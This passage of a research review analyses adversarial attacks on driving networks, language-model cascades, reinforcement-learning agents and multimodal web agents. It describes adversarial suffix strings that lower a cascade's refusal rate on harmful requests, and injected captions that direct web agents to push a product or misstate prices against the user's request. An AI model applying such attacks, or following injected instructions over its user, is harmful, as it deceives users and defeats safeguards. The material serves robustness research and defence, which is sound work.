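A mistake in the planned path therefore also changes the weights of the tracking module. VAD, a later network, performs similar tasks but represents the scene as vectors, such as a line for a lane boundary. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes VAD as having no clear divisions between modules.

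This way of training also helps an attacker, because it requires a usable gradient from the planned path back to the cameras, and anyone with the weights can compute the same gradient. UniAD's final step is an exception because it has no derivative. It adjusts the finished path to avoid areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied.

### Noise in every module

The module-wise attack by Wang and colleagues adds noise to UniAD's camera images and to four sets of features that pass between its modules. It leaves out the occupancy map because of that last step. The attack updates all five sets of noise together, in ten PGD-like steps, to increase the sum of the five task losses. A penalty keeps the noise small.

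The researchers compared it with two attacks that change only the images. One computes a new perturbation for each image, and the other uses a single perturbation for all of them. The planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds.

| Attack on UniAD | Road users tracked (recall) | Error in predicted vehicle movements | Planning error | Collision rate |
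|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 0.73 m | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One perturbation for all images | 9.5% | 1.12 m | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| New perturbation for each image | 5.1% | 1.42 m | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise in every module | 5.1% | 2.99 m | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The single perturbation made UniAD lose most of the road users it was tracking, yet the planning error rose by only 22 cm. Perhaps the right path in ordinary traffic seldom depends on most of the surrounding vehicles. An evaluator who looked only at tracking would have greatly overestimated the damage to planning.

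The last two rows have the same recall, so the extra planning error can't come from missing more road users. It probably comes from the noise added later in the pipeline, since the error in predicted movements doubled.

The module-wise attack had an unfair advantage, because adding noise between modules requires access to the car's software that a roadside attacker lacks. The 2.90 m figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve through the cameras, though reaching it would still require control over every pixel.

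### The same noise with three objectives

Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, then ran a more informative comparison. They added noise to every module of UniAD and VAD in three attacks that differed only in their objectives. Each attack took five steps, with noise limited to 0.2 per module.

- The module-wise attack used L_total for all the noise.
- The sub-loss attack gave each module's noise the loss of the nearest task, so that noise near the tracker tried to spoil tracking, and so on.
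- The plan-targeted attack used L_plan for all the noise.

The plan-targeted attack did the most damage, with a planning error of about 6.0 m on UniAD. (This figure is calculated from the paper's statement that a defence later cut the error by 3.49 m, or 58%.) The module-wise attack came second and was far stronger than the sub-loss attack. It has essentially the same objective as the attack that produced an error of 5.37 m in the earlier experiment, which used different noise limits.

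The gradients explain the gap between the module-wise and sub-loss attacks. Suppose δ is the noise added to the features that pass from the tracker to the motion module. The module-wise attack follows

∇_δ (L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan)

which includes the effect of δ on the final path. The sub-loss attack follows only the gradient of the neighbouring task's loss. It might use up its noise limit on mispredicting a parked car far behind, which raises L_motion but makes no difference to where the car should drive. Only the noise next to the planner has any reason to change the plan. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the sub-loss attack spreads its effort too widely to disrupt the parts that matter.

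The sub-loss attack runs several component attacks at once, and it did worst even though it disturbed every module. Attacking more parts doesn't help much if each part has a poor proxy objective. The module-wise attack is a compromise, since four of its five loss terms are proxies and the fifth is the planning error itself.

These results are evidence against moving the objective to an earlier stage, at least for networks like UniAD. Each attack covered a short differentiable chain, so the results don't show what would happen with a long closed loop or a broken gradient.

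### Training against noise in every module

Adversarial training means repeatedly attacking a network while training it to give the right output anyway. In the usual version for cameras, the attack changes only the images. Zhang and colleagues' method, MA²T, adds noise to every module and optimises that noise using the total loss, L_total. It also adjusts the weight of each task's loss during training, giving more weight to tasks whose loss is falling slowly. But the weights hardly moved from their starting value of 1. The weight for planning ended at 1.023 and the weight for mapping at 0.981.

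The researchers fine-tuned UniAD for three epochs, at a day per epoch, and VAD for ten epochs. The table shows planning errors in metres under attacks on the images. "PGD training" is ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of pixel limit.

| Attack | UniAD, original | UniAD, PGD training | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, original | VAD, PGD training | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
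| PGD | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

MA²T protected UniAD better than PGD training did under both attacks, and it reduced accuracy less on ordinary images. It cut the error under the plan-targeted attack from about 6.0 m to 2.5 m, which is still more than twice the original network's error without an attack.

The VAD results are harder to believe. The trained network has an error of 1.08 m on ordinary images but only 0.89 m under PGD, which is meant to increase the error. Either the attack failed or one of the numbers is wrong. If the figures are right, training reduced VAD's error under AutoAttack by 11 cm but increased its error on ordinary images by 35 cm.

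Training with L_total worked better than with each module's own loss or the planning loss alone, even though L_total wasn't the best objective for attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding noise at only one place during training, repeating each setting 20 times. Noise between the tracker and the motion module improved robustness most, and leaving it out reduced robustness most, which suggests that this connection is UniAD's weakest point.

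They also drove both networks in CARLA with a fixed noise pattern added to the camera images. The pattern lowered VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64, but UniAD's only from 39.42 to 37.91. VAD had seemed more robust on recorded images, so planning error poorly predicted which network would drive better under attack.

After MA²T training, UniAD scored 38.86 under attack. For VAD, the paper gives 35.39 in its results table and 26.87 in its text, which would mean either a nearly full recovery or hardly any. Nobody tested noise between the modules in the simulator, so the effect of the 5.37 m and 6.0 m errors on actual driving is unknown.

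### Steering and speed together

An attacker can also target several outputs of one network. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, searched for a single faint perturbation that would work on every frame of a driving video, making the network steer right and accelerate at the same time. Their objective is a weighted sum of two losses:

a_S · L_steering + a_A · L_acceleration

UniAda changes the weights as the search proceeds. If the attack is making progress on acceleration but not on steering, it raises a_S. The table gives the average change each version of the attack caused in CILRS on seven simulated videos and in MotionTransformer on seven real ones.

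| Objective | CILRS, steering | CILRS, speed | MotionTransformer, steering | MotionTransformer, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 23.7° | – | 3.26° | – |
| Acceleration only | – | 19.5 km/h | – | 9.82 km/h |
| Both, equal weights | 22.2° | 21.9 km/h | 3.08° | 1.13 km/h |
| Both, adaptive weights | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h |

With adaptive weights, the joint attack outperformed the single-aim attacks in every comparison, although one would expect an attack with two aims to do worse on each. On CILRS, the joint attack caused a steering error of 29.2°, compared with 23.7° for the steering-only attack. All the searches chose from the same set of perturbations, so the steering-only search evidently missed stronger ones that the joint search found.

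The second objective may have led the search to patterns that affect both controls. In one video, the speed error kept rising even after most of the weight had moved to steering.

Equal weights were much less reliable. On MotionTransformer, an attack on acceleration alone changed the speed by almost 10 km/h, but a joint attack with equal weights barely changed it. A joint attack may therefore fail only because its weights were badly chosen, so an evaluator should also run the single-objective versions.

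The module-wise attack on UniAD also combined several losses, but it was less effective than the attack on planning alone. This is compatible with the UniAda result because UniAda's researchers aimed to cause both errors and measured both. The comparison on UniAD counted only the planned path, so the module-wise attack's other four losses could steer the search away from changing that path.

UniAda needs the network's weights, and the researchers tested it only in open loop, on fixed videos. Perturbations made for CILRS also had much less effect on CILR, a closely related network.

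### Cascades of language models

A cascade saves money by using a strong language model only when it seems necessary. The cheap model f¹ answers the query x first. A decision module g¹, usually another small language model, reads the query and answer, then either accepts the answer or passes the query to the stronger model f². Longer cascades repeat this step.

UniAD runs every module on every image, but a cascade may answer a query without running its best model. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades by adding a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a query. In one set of attacks, they had full access to the models and optimised the string against the cheap model alone, the decision module alone, or both.

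The attack on the decision module tries to make it accept wrong answers and pass on right ones. The joint attack builds its string in stages:

1. It adds two tokens that make the cheap model's answer wrong.
2. It adds two more that steer the decision module, preferring tokens that leave the wrong answer unchanged or at least still wrong.
3. It repeats both steps.

The preference in step 2 is necessary because the cheap model also reads the new tokens, which might otherwise correct the mistake from step 1. The attacker can also set the share of wrong answers sent on to the stronger model, from zero, which does the most damage to accuracy, to one, which drives up the cost.

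The next table gives results for a cascade of GPT-2, a BERT decision module and Phi-3-medium. Headlines is a set of 200 test questions about whether a news headline reports a rise or fall in the gold price. Cost is in the study's own units, based on the number of tokens weighted by model size. The last column averages the published accuracies on Headlines and four other datasets.

| Attack | Accuracy, Headlines | Cost, Headlines | Passed to Phi-3, Headlines | Mean accuracy, five datasets |
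|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.4 | 55.0% | 74.1% |
| Random string | 69.5% | 16.8 | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2 alone | 69.0% | 20.2 | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Decision module alone | 46.5% | 15.2 | 45.0% | 51.1% |
| Both, to reduce accuracy | 23.0% | 7.3 | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Both, to raise cost | 63.0% | 22.5 | 84.5% | 66.5% |
| No attack, Phi-3 answers everything | 76.0% | 25.2 | 100% | 74.2% |

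Optimising the string against GPT-2 alone was no better than adding random tokens, either on Headlines or on average, though it did make the cascade more expensive. Attacking the decision module alone was much more effective, and the joint attack was far more effective still.

The results followed the same order on a second cascade with a better cheap model, Qwen2.5-3B. Mean accuracy over five tasks was 88.1% without an attack, 77.1% with a random string, 74.0% when the attack targeted the cheap model, 64.8% when it targeted the decision module, and 27.5% when it targeted both.

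### Why early errors don't always survive

A two-model cascade can give a wrong answer in two ways:

P(wrong) = P(f¹ is wrong and g¹ accepts) + P(g¹ passes the query on and f² is wrong)

A mistake by the weaker model, f¹, affects only the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack makes f¹ wrong on 80 of 100 queries. If the decision module still works, it might send 72 of those 80 to the stronger model. If the stronger model is right three times in four, it corrects 54 of them. Assuming the module accepts the 20 answers f¹ got right, the cascade gets 26 queries wrong and scores 74%.

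If the attack also fools the decision module, the cheap model still gives 80 wrong answers, but the module passes on only 8 of them. The stronger model corrects 6 of those 8, and the cascade scores 26%.

The same thing happened with a headline reporting that gold and silver had crashed. Without the adversarial string, GPT-2 wrongly labelled it "neutral", but the decision module rejected the answer and passed the headline to Phi-3. With the string attached, GPT-2 answered "up" and the module accepted it, so the headline never reached Phi-3, which could have corrected the error.

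Attacking only the decision module has a different limit, because the module can only accept mistakes that the small model makes. GPT-2 makes many even without an attack. In another experiment with the same three models, it answered 48.0% of questions correctly before the attack. The joint attack lowered this to 16.0% and reduced the decision module's accuracy from 86.5% to 18.0%.

A three-model cascade provides some support for this explanation. On a set of harmful requests, attacking the first decision module alone reduced the refusal rate from 98.0% to 64.0%. The same attack on the second module left the rate at 83.0%, about the same as with a random string. The second model was presumably better at refusing than the first, so the second module would have had fewer bad answers to accept.

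The joint attack was also weaker at the second stage, where it left a refusal rate of 58.0%, compared with 31.0% at the first. Many queries stop before the second stage, so an attack there affects fewer of them.

A joint attack on the first stage of this three-model cascade lowered accuracy on a reading-comprehension test from 81.0% to 12.5%. The paper's most striking figure, an accuracy loss of 84.6%, is this drop relative to the original accuracy.

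### Accuracy against cost

An attacker can't maximise both the loss of accuracy and the increase in cost. The joint attack that reduced accuracy to 23.0% on Headlines also cut the cost almost by half, because most queries stopped at GPT-2. The version that raised the cost by 67% sent most queries to Phi-3, which answered many of them correctly.

The cost attack also has a natural limit. Its largest reported effect was a 148.9% increase on the reading-comprehension test, from 102.4 to 254.9, while using the strong model for every query would have cost 277.2. In all published results, the cascade under attack still cost less than the strong model alone would have cost without an attack.

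Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is generally less accurate than its strongest model, even when nobody attacks it. Their proof assumes that the strongest model would do at least as well as the earlier models on the queries they answer. This wasn't true on Headlines, where the cascade answered four more questions correctly than Phi-3 did alone.

The results under attack support the claim much better. In the other experiment with the same models, the adversarial strings reduced the cascade's accuracy to 21.0%, while Phi-3 alone scored 63.0% on the same altered queries. But the strings were optimised against GPT-2 and the decision module. A string optimised against Phi-3 would probably have lowered its accuracy further, so the gap of 42 percentage points overstates the difference in robustness.

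The joint attack clearly beats attacks on single parts, but nobody knows how close it comes to the best possible attack string. The study doesn't compare it with an end-to-end attack that optimises the cascade's final answer.

### Other cascades and simple filters

The strings also affected cascades that the attacker had never optimised against. A cascade of Grok 3 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 94.0% to 74.5%, and one of GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o fell from 93.5% to 74.0%. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the optimisation, because the researchers didn't try random strings on these cascades, and random strings had lowered the GPT-2 cascade's score on Headlines by 8.5 percentage points.

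Most of the strings look like gibberish, so Sun and colleagues tested filters that trim suspicious text from the end of a query. Against the joint attack on Headlines, the best filter raised accuracy from 23.0% to 50.0%, still well below the original 78.0%. Stricter filters caught more attacks but interfered with ordinary queries more often. The attacker hadn't optimised the strings to get past these filters, so an adaptive attack could well undo some of the filters' benefit.

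## Reinforcement-learning agents: choosing the worst action first, then the input

Most of the attacks on UniAD targeted one planned path at a time. Attacking an agent that plays a game or walks for hundreds of steps is harder, because a wrong action now can make later mistakes more or less damaging.

At each step, the environment is in a true state sₜ, and the attacker replaces the agent's observation with some s̃ₜ that differs from sₜ by at most ε. The true state stays the same, so all the damage comes from the agent's own actions. The attacker wants to minimise the agent's total reward:

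Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is drawn from π(s̃ₜ)

The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Most of these agents use a single network, so π includes every step from observation to action.

### Why the worst steps don't add up to the worst attack

The simple gradient attacks are component attacks because they target the policy's output at each step separately rather than the total reward. MinBest makes the agent's preferred action less likely. MinQ steers the agent towards the action to which its own network assigns the lowest value, and MaxDiff changes the action probabilities as much as possible.

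Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, prove that each of these attacks can miss the strongest one. Their proof for MinBest uses a small decision problem, illustrated here with invented numbers. An agent can leave through a side door for a reward of 5, or walk down a corridor and choose again at the end, where a good choice earns 10 and a bad one earns 0. Normally it takes the corridor 80% of the time and then chooses well 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2.

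Suppose the attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.6. MinBest pushes against the preferred action both times. The agent takes the corridor 60% of the time, chooses well there 30% of the time, and earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average. A better attack pushes towards the preferred action at the first step, so that the agent always takes the corridor, and against it at the second. The agent then earns 3 on average.

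A long sequence of false observations can do much more damage than a single one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world in which the agent looks up the best move for each cell in a table, and the attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. One misread position would usually cause only a short detour. An attacker who plans ahead makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly, even though the table gives the correct move for every true position.

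### Learning the perturbation directly

Zhang and colleagues train an adversary to plan ahead by reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together form one larger environment for the adversary, which learns as follows:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The attack clips s + Δ to the permitted range.
3. The agent acts on the result, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
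4. The adversary receives −r, and PPO updates its network.

This is an end-to-end attack, but it needs no gradients through the agent or the environment, so it avoids the exploding gradients of long rollouts. The attacker only has to be able to run the agent. In principle, for any fixed agent that acts on the current observation alone, the optimal solution to the adversary's learning problem is the strongest possible attack. On two simulated robots, the Ant and the HalfCheetah, the learned adversary made the agent run backwards, while the strongest earlier attack had made it almost stop.

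Images make the learning problem much harder. An agent for Atari games usually receives four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The adversary has to learn by trial and error how to change all of them, with only one number per step as feedback.

### PA-AD: a director and an actor

Sun, Zheng and their co-authors divide this problem in two. Their attack, PA-AD, has a "director", which learns by reinforcement learning, and an "actor", which is an ordinary gradient attack and learns nothing. Each step works like this:

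1. The director reads the true state s and outputs a direction d, which has one number per action. The numbers add up to zero, because making one action more likely makes others less likely.
2. The actor looks for a permitted observation s̃ that moves the agent's action probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on s̃, and the environment returns a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and updates its policy.

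In symbols, the actor maximises ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ while keeping π(s̃) − π(s) parallel to d. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the director chooses a target action, and the actor tries to raise that action's score above the others. For a robot with continuous actions, the director chooses a target such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to it as possible.

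An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a direction has at most 17 free numbers, because the last follows from the others. A direct adversary has to choose 28,224 numbers. The actor still has to set every pixel, but it can compute the pixel values from the agent's gradients.

The actor's task on its own is a component attack on the policy's output. PA-AD as a whole is an end-to-end attack, because the director uses the agent's actual reward to learn which output to target. The zero-movement attack on Embodied Active Defense instead targeted one policy output that the attack's designers had chosen in advance. If holding still had turned out to be harmless, that part of the objective would not have corrected the choice.

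### What the optimality theorem requires

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, combined with the actor, gives the strongest possible attack for any limit ε. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and actions, that the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, that the attacker knows this policy, and that the actor solves its problem exactly.

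Under these conditions, choosing the worst action first and then the input does not weaken the attack, because the observation can affect the reward only through the agent's action. Two altered observations that produce the same action probabilities are equally useful to the attacker.

The director also doesn't need to choose how far to push. Sun and colleagues use an earlier result about an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour in only one state. As the attacker moves the action probabilities in that state along a straight line, the agent's expected reward keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant. So if a small push in some direction lowers the reward, the largest permitted push in that direction lowers it at least as much.

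The version they tested doesn't meet all of these conditions. For agents that choose actions at random from their probabilities, the actor maximises an easier objective,

‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ + λ · cos(π(s̃) − π(s), d)

where the cosine rewards movement in roughly the right direction. It usually takes a single gradient step, and the director may not find its best policy either. The weight λ turned out to matter little. Values from 0.2 to 5 left the score in Pong, a table-tennis game, between −18 and −20, where −21 is the lowest possible.

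### Rewards on games and simulated robots

The next table gives average rewards for all four simulated robots and four of the 13 combinations of game and agent that Sun and colleagues tested. "Best simple attack" is the strongest attack that treats each step separately. "Direct" is the adversary that outputs the perturbation itself.

| Agent | Numbers in observation | No attack | Random noise | Best simple attack | Direct | PA-AD |
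|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28,224 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 28,224 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 28,224 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 28,224 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
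| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On the games, the direct adversary did about as well as random noise in all 13 combinations, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. The simple attacks did far more damage with perturbations that the direct adversary could also have chosen, so its search failed to find them. This is one of the clearest examples of component attacks beating an end-to-end attack. On the robots, whose observations are much smaller, the direct adversary beat the best simple attack every time.

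Agents earned the lowest reward under PA-AD in all 13 game tests, though its lead on Seaquest is too small to be meaningful. PA-AD was also the strongest attack on three of the four robots. Its largest lead over the direct adversary was on the Ant, which has by far the largest observation of the four.

The size of the search only partly explains the difference. In MountainCar, a simple control problem whose observation has only two numbers, the direct adversary reduced the reward to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Rewards there are sparse, so an adversary that explores at random gets little useful feedback. PA-AD has a better starting point because its actor changes the agent's behaviour as much as it can even before the director has learned anything.

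PA-AD also has more access to the agent, since its actor needs the agent's weights and the direct adversary doesn't. The experiments don't include a direct adversary that could use the agent's gradients, so they don't separate the benefit of dividing the search from the benefit of the extra information.

The direct method also depends heavily on its settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method on the Walker. Only one of the direct adversary's combinations brought the reward below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, about the same as without an attack. Around a fifth of PA-AD's combinations brought the reward below 2,000. An evaluator who trained a single direct adversary would therefore probably have concluded that the Walker was robust.

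In 11 of the 13 game tests, the perturbations were too small to be practical. The limit was less than half of one step on the usual 0–255 colour scale, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary image would round the changes away. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's computer. PA-AD also succeeded with larger changes. With a limit of 3/255, it cut the RoadRunner score of an agent trained for robustness from 39,102 to 1,366, while the next-best attack cut it to 9,808.

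### Testing robust agents with more than one attack

Zhang and colleagues had used their direct adversary to train robust agents, alternating between improving the adversary and improving the agent. Their best Ant agent earned a reward of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 (70%) under the direct adversary. Under PA-AD it earned only 220 (4%), even though the optimality theorem doesn't cover this agent because it has a memory.

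Sun and colleagues then trained agents against PA-AD in the same way. Their Ant agent earned 2,986 under PA-AD. Their Hopper agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the direct adversary. Agents seem to adapt to the attack they train against, so testing them with that attack alone overstates their robustness.

Both designs are still in use. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), a paper on robust training, says that splitting the attack into two parts makes image-based games manageable. *SAJA* (2025) and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) both describe robust training in which an adversary picks a harmful action and a gradient attack then finds the observation. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead trains a direct adversary against a frozen agent.

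### Agents with memory or a purifier

An agent with a memory breaks the argument that the observation matters only through the current action, because an altered frame also changes what the agent remembers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that combines each frame with a running internal summary of the scene. They narrowed the search in a different way from PA-AD:

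1. They ran PGD on 600 frames, looking for pixel changes that lower the agent's own estimate of its future reward.
2. They extracted the 32 patterns that best summarise those changes.
3. During the attack, they adjusted only the strengths of these 32 patterns, not all 12,288 pixel values.

On a simulated walking task, CIVA's smaller search found a stronger attack than a search over all the pixels with the same objective and the same limit. CIVA cut the average reward from 952 to 704, while the full search cut it to 832. The full search also lacked CIVA's smoothing over time, but removing the smoothing from CIVA made almost no difference.

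CIVA's objective is a proxy, however, because making the agent expect less reward doesn't guarantee that it earns less. The choice of proxy mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues built the patterns from the agent's prediction of its immediate reward, the agent earned a reward of 906, compared with 787 under PA-AD on the same task. Each result averages only five episodes.

Choosing the worst action helps little if the actor can't find an input change that makes the agent take it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested PA-AD on an agent that cleans its observations with a diffusion model. An ordinary agent scores about 34 in the game Freeway. With pixel changes of up to 15/255, the defended agent scored 29.0 under PA-AD, the same as under a simple PGD attack, and PA-AD changed its action on only about 10%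 of steps.

Their own attack uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false frames, and can, for example, remove pedestrians from a driving scene. It reduced the Freeway score to 10.6. But it doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so this result doesn't show that an attack stronger than PA-AD exists within PA-AD's limit.

### STA: choosing when to attack and which input

Driving agents often receive numbers as well as images. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks driving policies in the CARLA simulator that receive a camera image together with the car's speed and planned waypoints. Like the delay attack on camera-lidar systems, it replaces one input with an old reading rather than adding noise. The old reading is either the image or the numbers from ten steps earlier. An attacker would need access to the car's software or internal network to make this replacement.

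The adversary receives the current observation, the action the policy would normally take and the number of attacks left. At each step, it chooses whether to attack and which input to delay. It learns by reinforcement learning and earns a reward only if the car crashes soon after an attack. The part that chooses the input learns only from steps on which an attack took place. STA divides the search differently from PA-AD, but it also keeps the final objective.

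Xiong and Chang also derive a formula for how much a delay should change the policy's action. The policy turns each input m into a vector of features zₘ. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to all the features, and Jₘ is the part of J that belongs to input m, then a delay of k steps changes the action by approximately

‖Jₘ · (zₘ,ₜ₋ₖ − zₘ,ₜ)‖

Going by the formula, an attacker would delay the input that the policy is more sensitive to and that has changed more during the delay. On a straight, empty road, the image from ten steps ago looks almost the same as the current one, so delaying the image has little effect. If the car is braking hard, an old speed reading may be badly wrong.

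Their selection rule compares the size of Jₘ with the size of the change in features, and the product of the two is only an upper limit on the effect. A large change has no effect if it is in features the policy doesn't use, like the change in u in the toy example. Like MaxDiff, the formula also covers only one action rather than the whole drive. STA doesn't compute the formula, which is an argument for letting the adversary choose between inputs. The adversary learns from crashes which input to choose.

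The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps and included up to 30 attacks. PPO and SAC are policies trained with standard algorithms, and DARRL comes from earlier work on robust driving. The last column shows results for a policy based on a vision-language model.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
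| Delay one input at random | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Delay both inputs at random times | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| PGD noise with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| STA | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

The comparison with random delays is the most useful, because both attacks use the same perturbations. Against PPO, learning when and what to delay raised the collision rate from 4.0% to 35.6%. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two choices, and Xiong and Chang don't report how often STA delayed each input.

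PGD noise is a different kind of perturbation, so its results are weak evidence of how well either search worked. Its lead on DARRL shows that an evaluator needs to test both kinds of perturbation. The difference on SAC is only about four episodes in 250.

Against PPO, STA also used 17.8% fewer attacks than the PGD method. This doesn't necessarily mean it was more selective, because a crash ends the episode and leaves some attacks unused.

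The vision-language result is the most dramatic but the least certain. The policy's text instruction never changes, so STA could delay only the images, and any advantage over random delays must come from timing. For all four attack methods, the published variances in the number of attacks on this policy are almost identical to those for PPO. This looks like a copying error, so the 62% figure needs independent replication.

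## Web agents and robots: attacking the captioner or the image encoder

The strongest attacks on game and driving agents needed the policy's weights or many practice runs. An attacker often has neither for a web agent, which carries out tasks for a user in a browser, because its policy is usually a commercial language model with secret weights. But some web agents also use a small public model, called a captioner, to describe the pictures on a page in words for the policy. An attacker can download the captioner and compute gradients through it.

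In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and an online shop. Each agent's policy takes a screenshot, the page's text and the captions as input, then chooses an action such as clicking a link or posting a comment.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks, each pairing a user's request with a conflicting goal for the attacker. The attacker might want the agent to put a certain product in the cart or tell the user the wrong price. A script checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Every task starts on the page with the attacker's content, so the success rates don't account for the chance that the agent would never open that page.

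The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can edit only their own listing. In the image attacks, they change one picture by at most 16/256 of the colour range. The picture fills less than 5% of the screenshot.

### Attacking one picture through the captioner or through CLIP

The captioner attack uses PGD to make the captioner write a text z that the attacker has chosen. If x is the original picture and δ the perturbation, the attack maximises

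log p(z | x + δ)

where p is the probability the captioner assigns to z. The text can be a false description or an order. One caption told the agent to recommend a particular motorcycle whatever the user had asked for.

Without a public captioner, the attacker needs a stand-in for the policy's own image processing. Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, a public model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP's training gives a picture and its description similar vectors. The attack maximises

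Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))]

where Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th version. The text z describes what the attacker wants the agent to see, such as "a red chair", and z⁻ describes what is really there, such as "sofa".

The table gives results for agents that use GPT-4o as their policy.

| Attack | Weights the attacker uses | Captions with the attacker's message | Attacker's goal achieved |
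|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the listing | None | – | 40% |
| Image, through the captioner | The agent's captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Image, through CLIP; GPT-4o writes the captions | Four CLIP models | 38% | 19% |
| Image, through CLIP; no captions | Four CLIP models | – | 10% |

The captioner attack almost always corrupted the caption, but the policy acted on it only about a third of the time, so measuring only the captions would have overestimated the damage about threefold.

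The captioner attack had a large advantage over the CLIP attack because it used the exact weights of a model inside the agent, so the results don't show that captioners are inherently more vulnerable than image encoders. Transfer from CLIP also depended on using the negative text z⁻ and more than one CLIP version. In a separate test on GPT-4V, an older model, 71% of the altered pictures produced the intended caption. This fell to 46% without the negative text, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP version.

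The rest of the page also weakens the attack. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was large relative to the screenshot and no text described the original, but 13% of the time when the picture was small and such text was present.

The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time against an agent using GPT-4V, more than twice its rate against GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. But they selected their injected text for its effect on GPT-4V, so the wording may explain some of the gap.

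### Tracing the attack through a graph

Wu and colleagues draw an agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that reads its output. For every output c, they ask whether a later component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. If so, the adversarial influence AdvIn(c) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The weight of an edge e is the average over many runs:

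λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

In the captioner agent, the edge from the captioner to the policy has a weight of 0.92, and the edge carrying the policy's actions has a weight of 0.31. This drop measures how much of the attack the policy stops. An edge's weight depends only on what comes before it, so an evaluator can reuse the 0.92 after replacing the policy.

An edge weight is an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed if the attacker does nothing further downstream. The limit applies only to that attack. A better perturbation could corrupt more than the 38% of captions that the CLIP attack corrupted, which would raise the weight of that edge.

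The researchers then added components. A reflexion agent has an evaluator, which reads the record of the policy's attempt and either accepts it or writes advice for another try. A tree-search agent has a value function, which scores several possible actions so that the agent can choose the best. The researchers gave a component the adversarial caption to simulate an attack on it, or a clean caption to protect it.

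| Agent | Only the policy attacked | Only the new component attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added component | 31% | – | – |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 8% | 36% |
| With a value function | 26% | 8% | 38% |

With a clean evaluator, the attacker achieved its goal in 18% of tasks on an accepted first attempt and in another 7% on the second attempt. When the evaluator also read the false caption, it accepted bad attempts slightly more often, rejected some good ones, and in 6% of tasks wrote advice that served the attacker. Like the decision module in a cascade of language models, the evaluator protected the agent only when it was not attacked itself.

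The differences are fairly small. Out of 200 tasks, an increase from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, and an increase from 31% to 38% is 14. Both added components had similar effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

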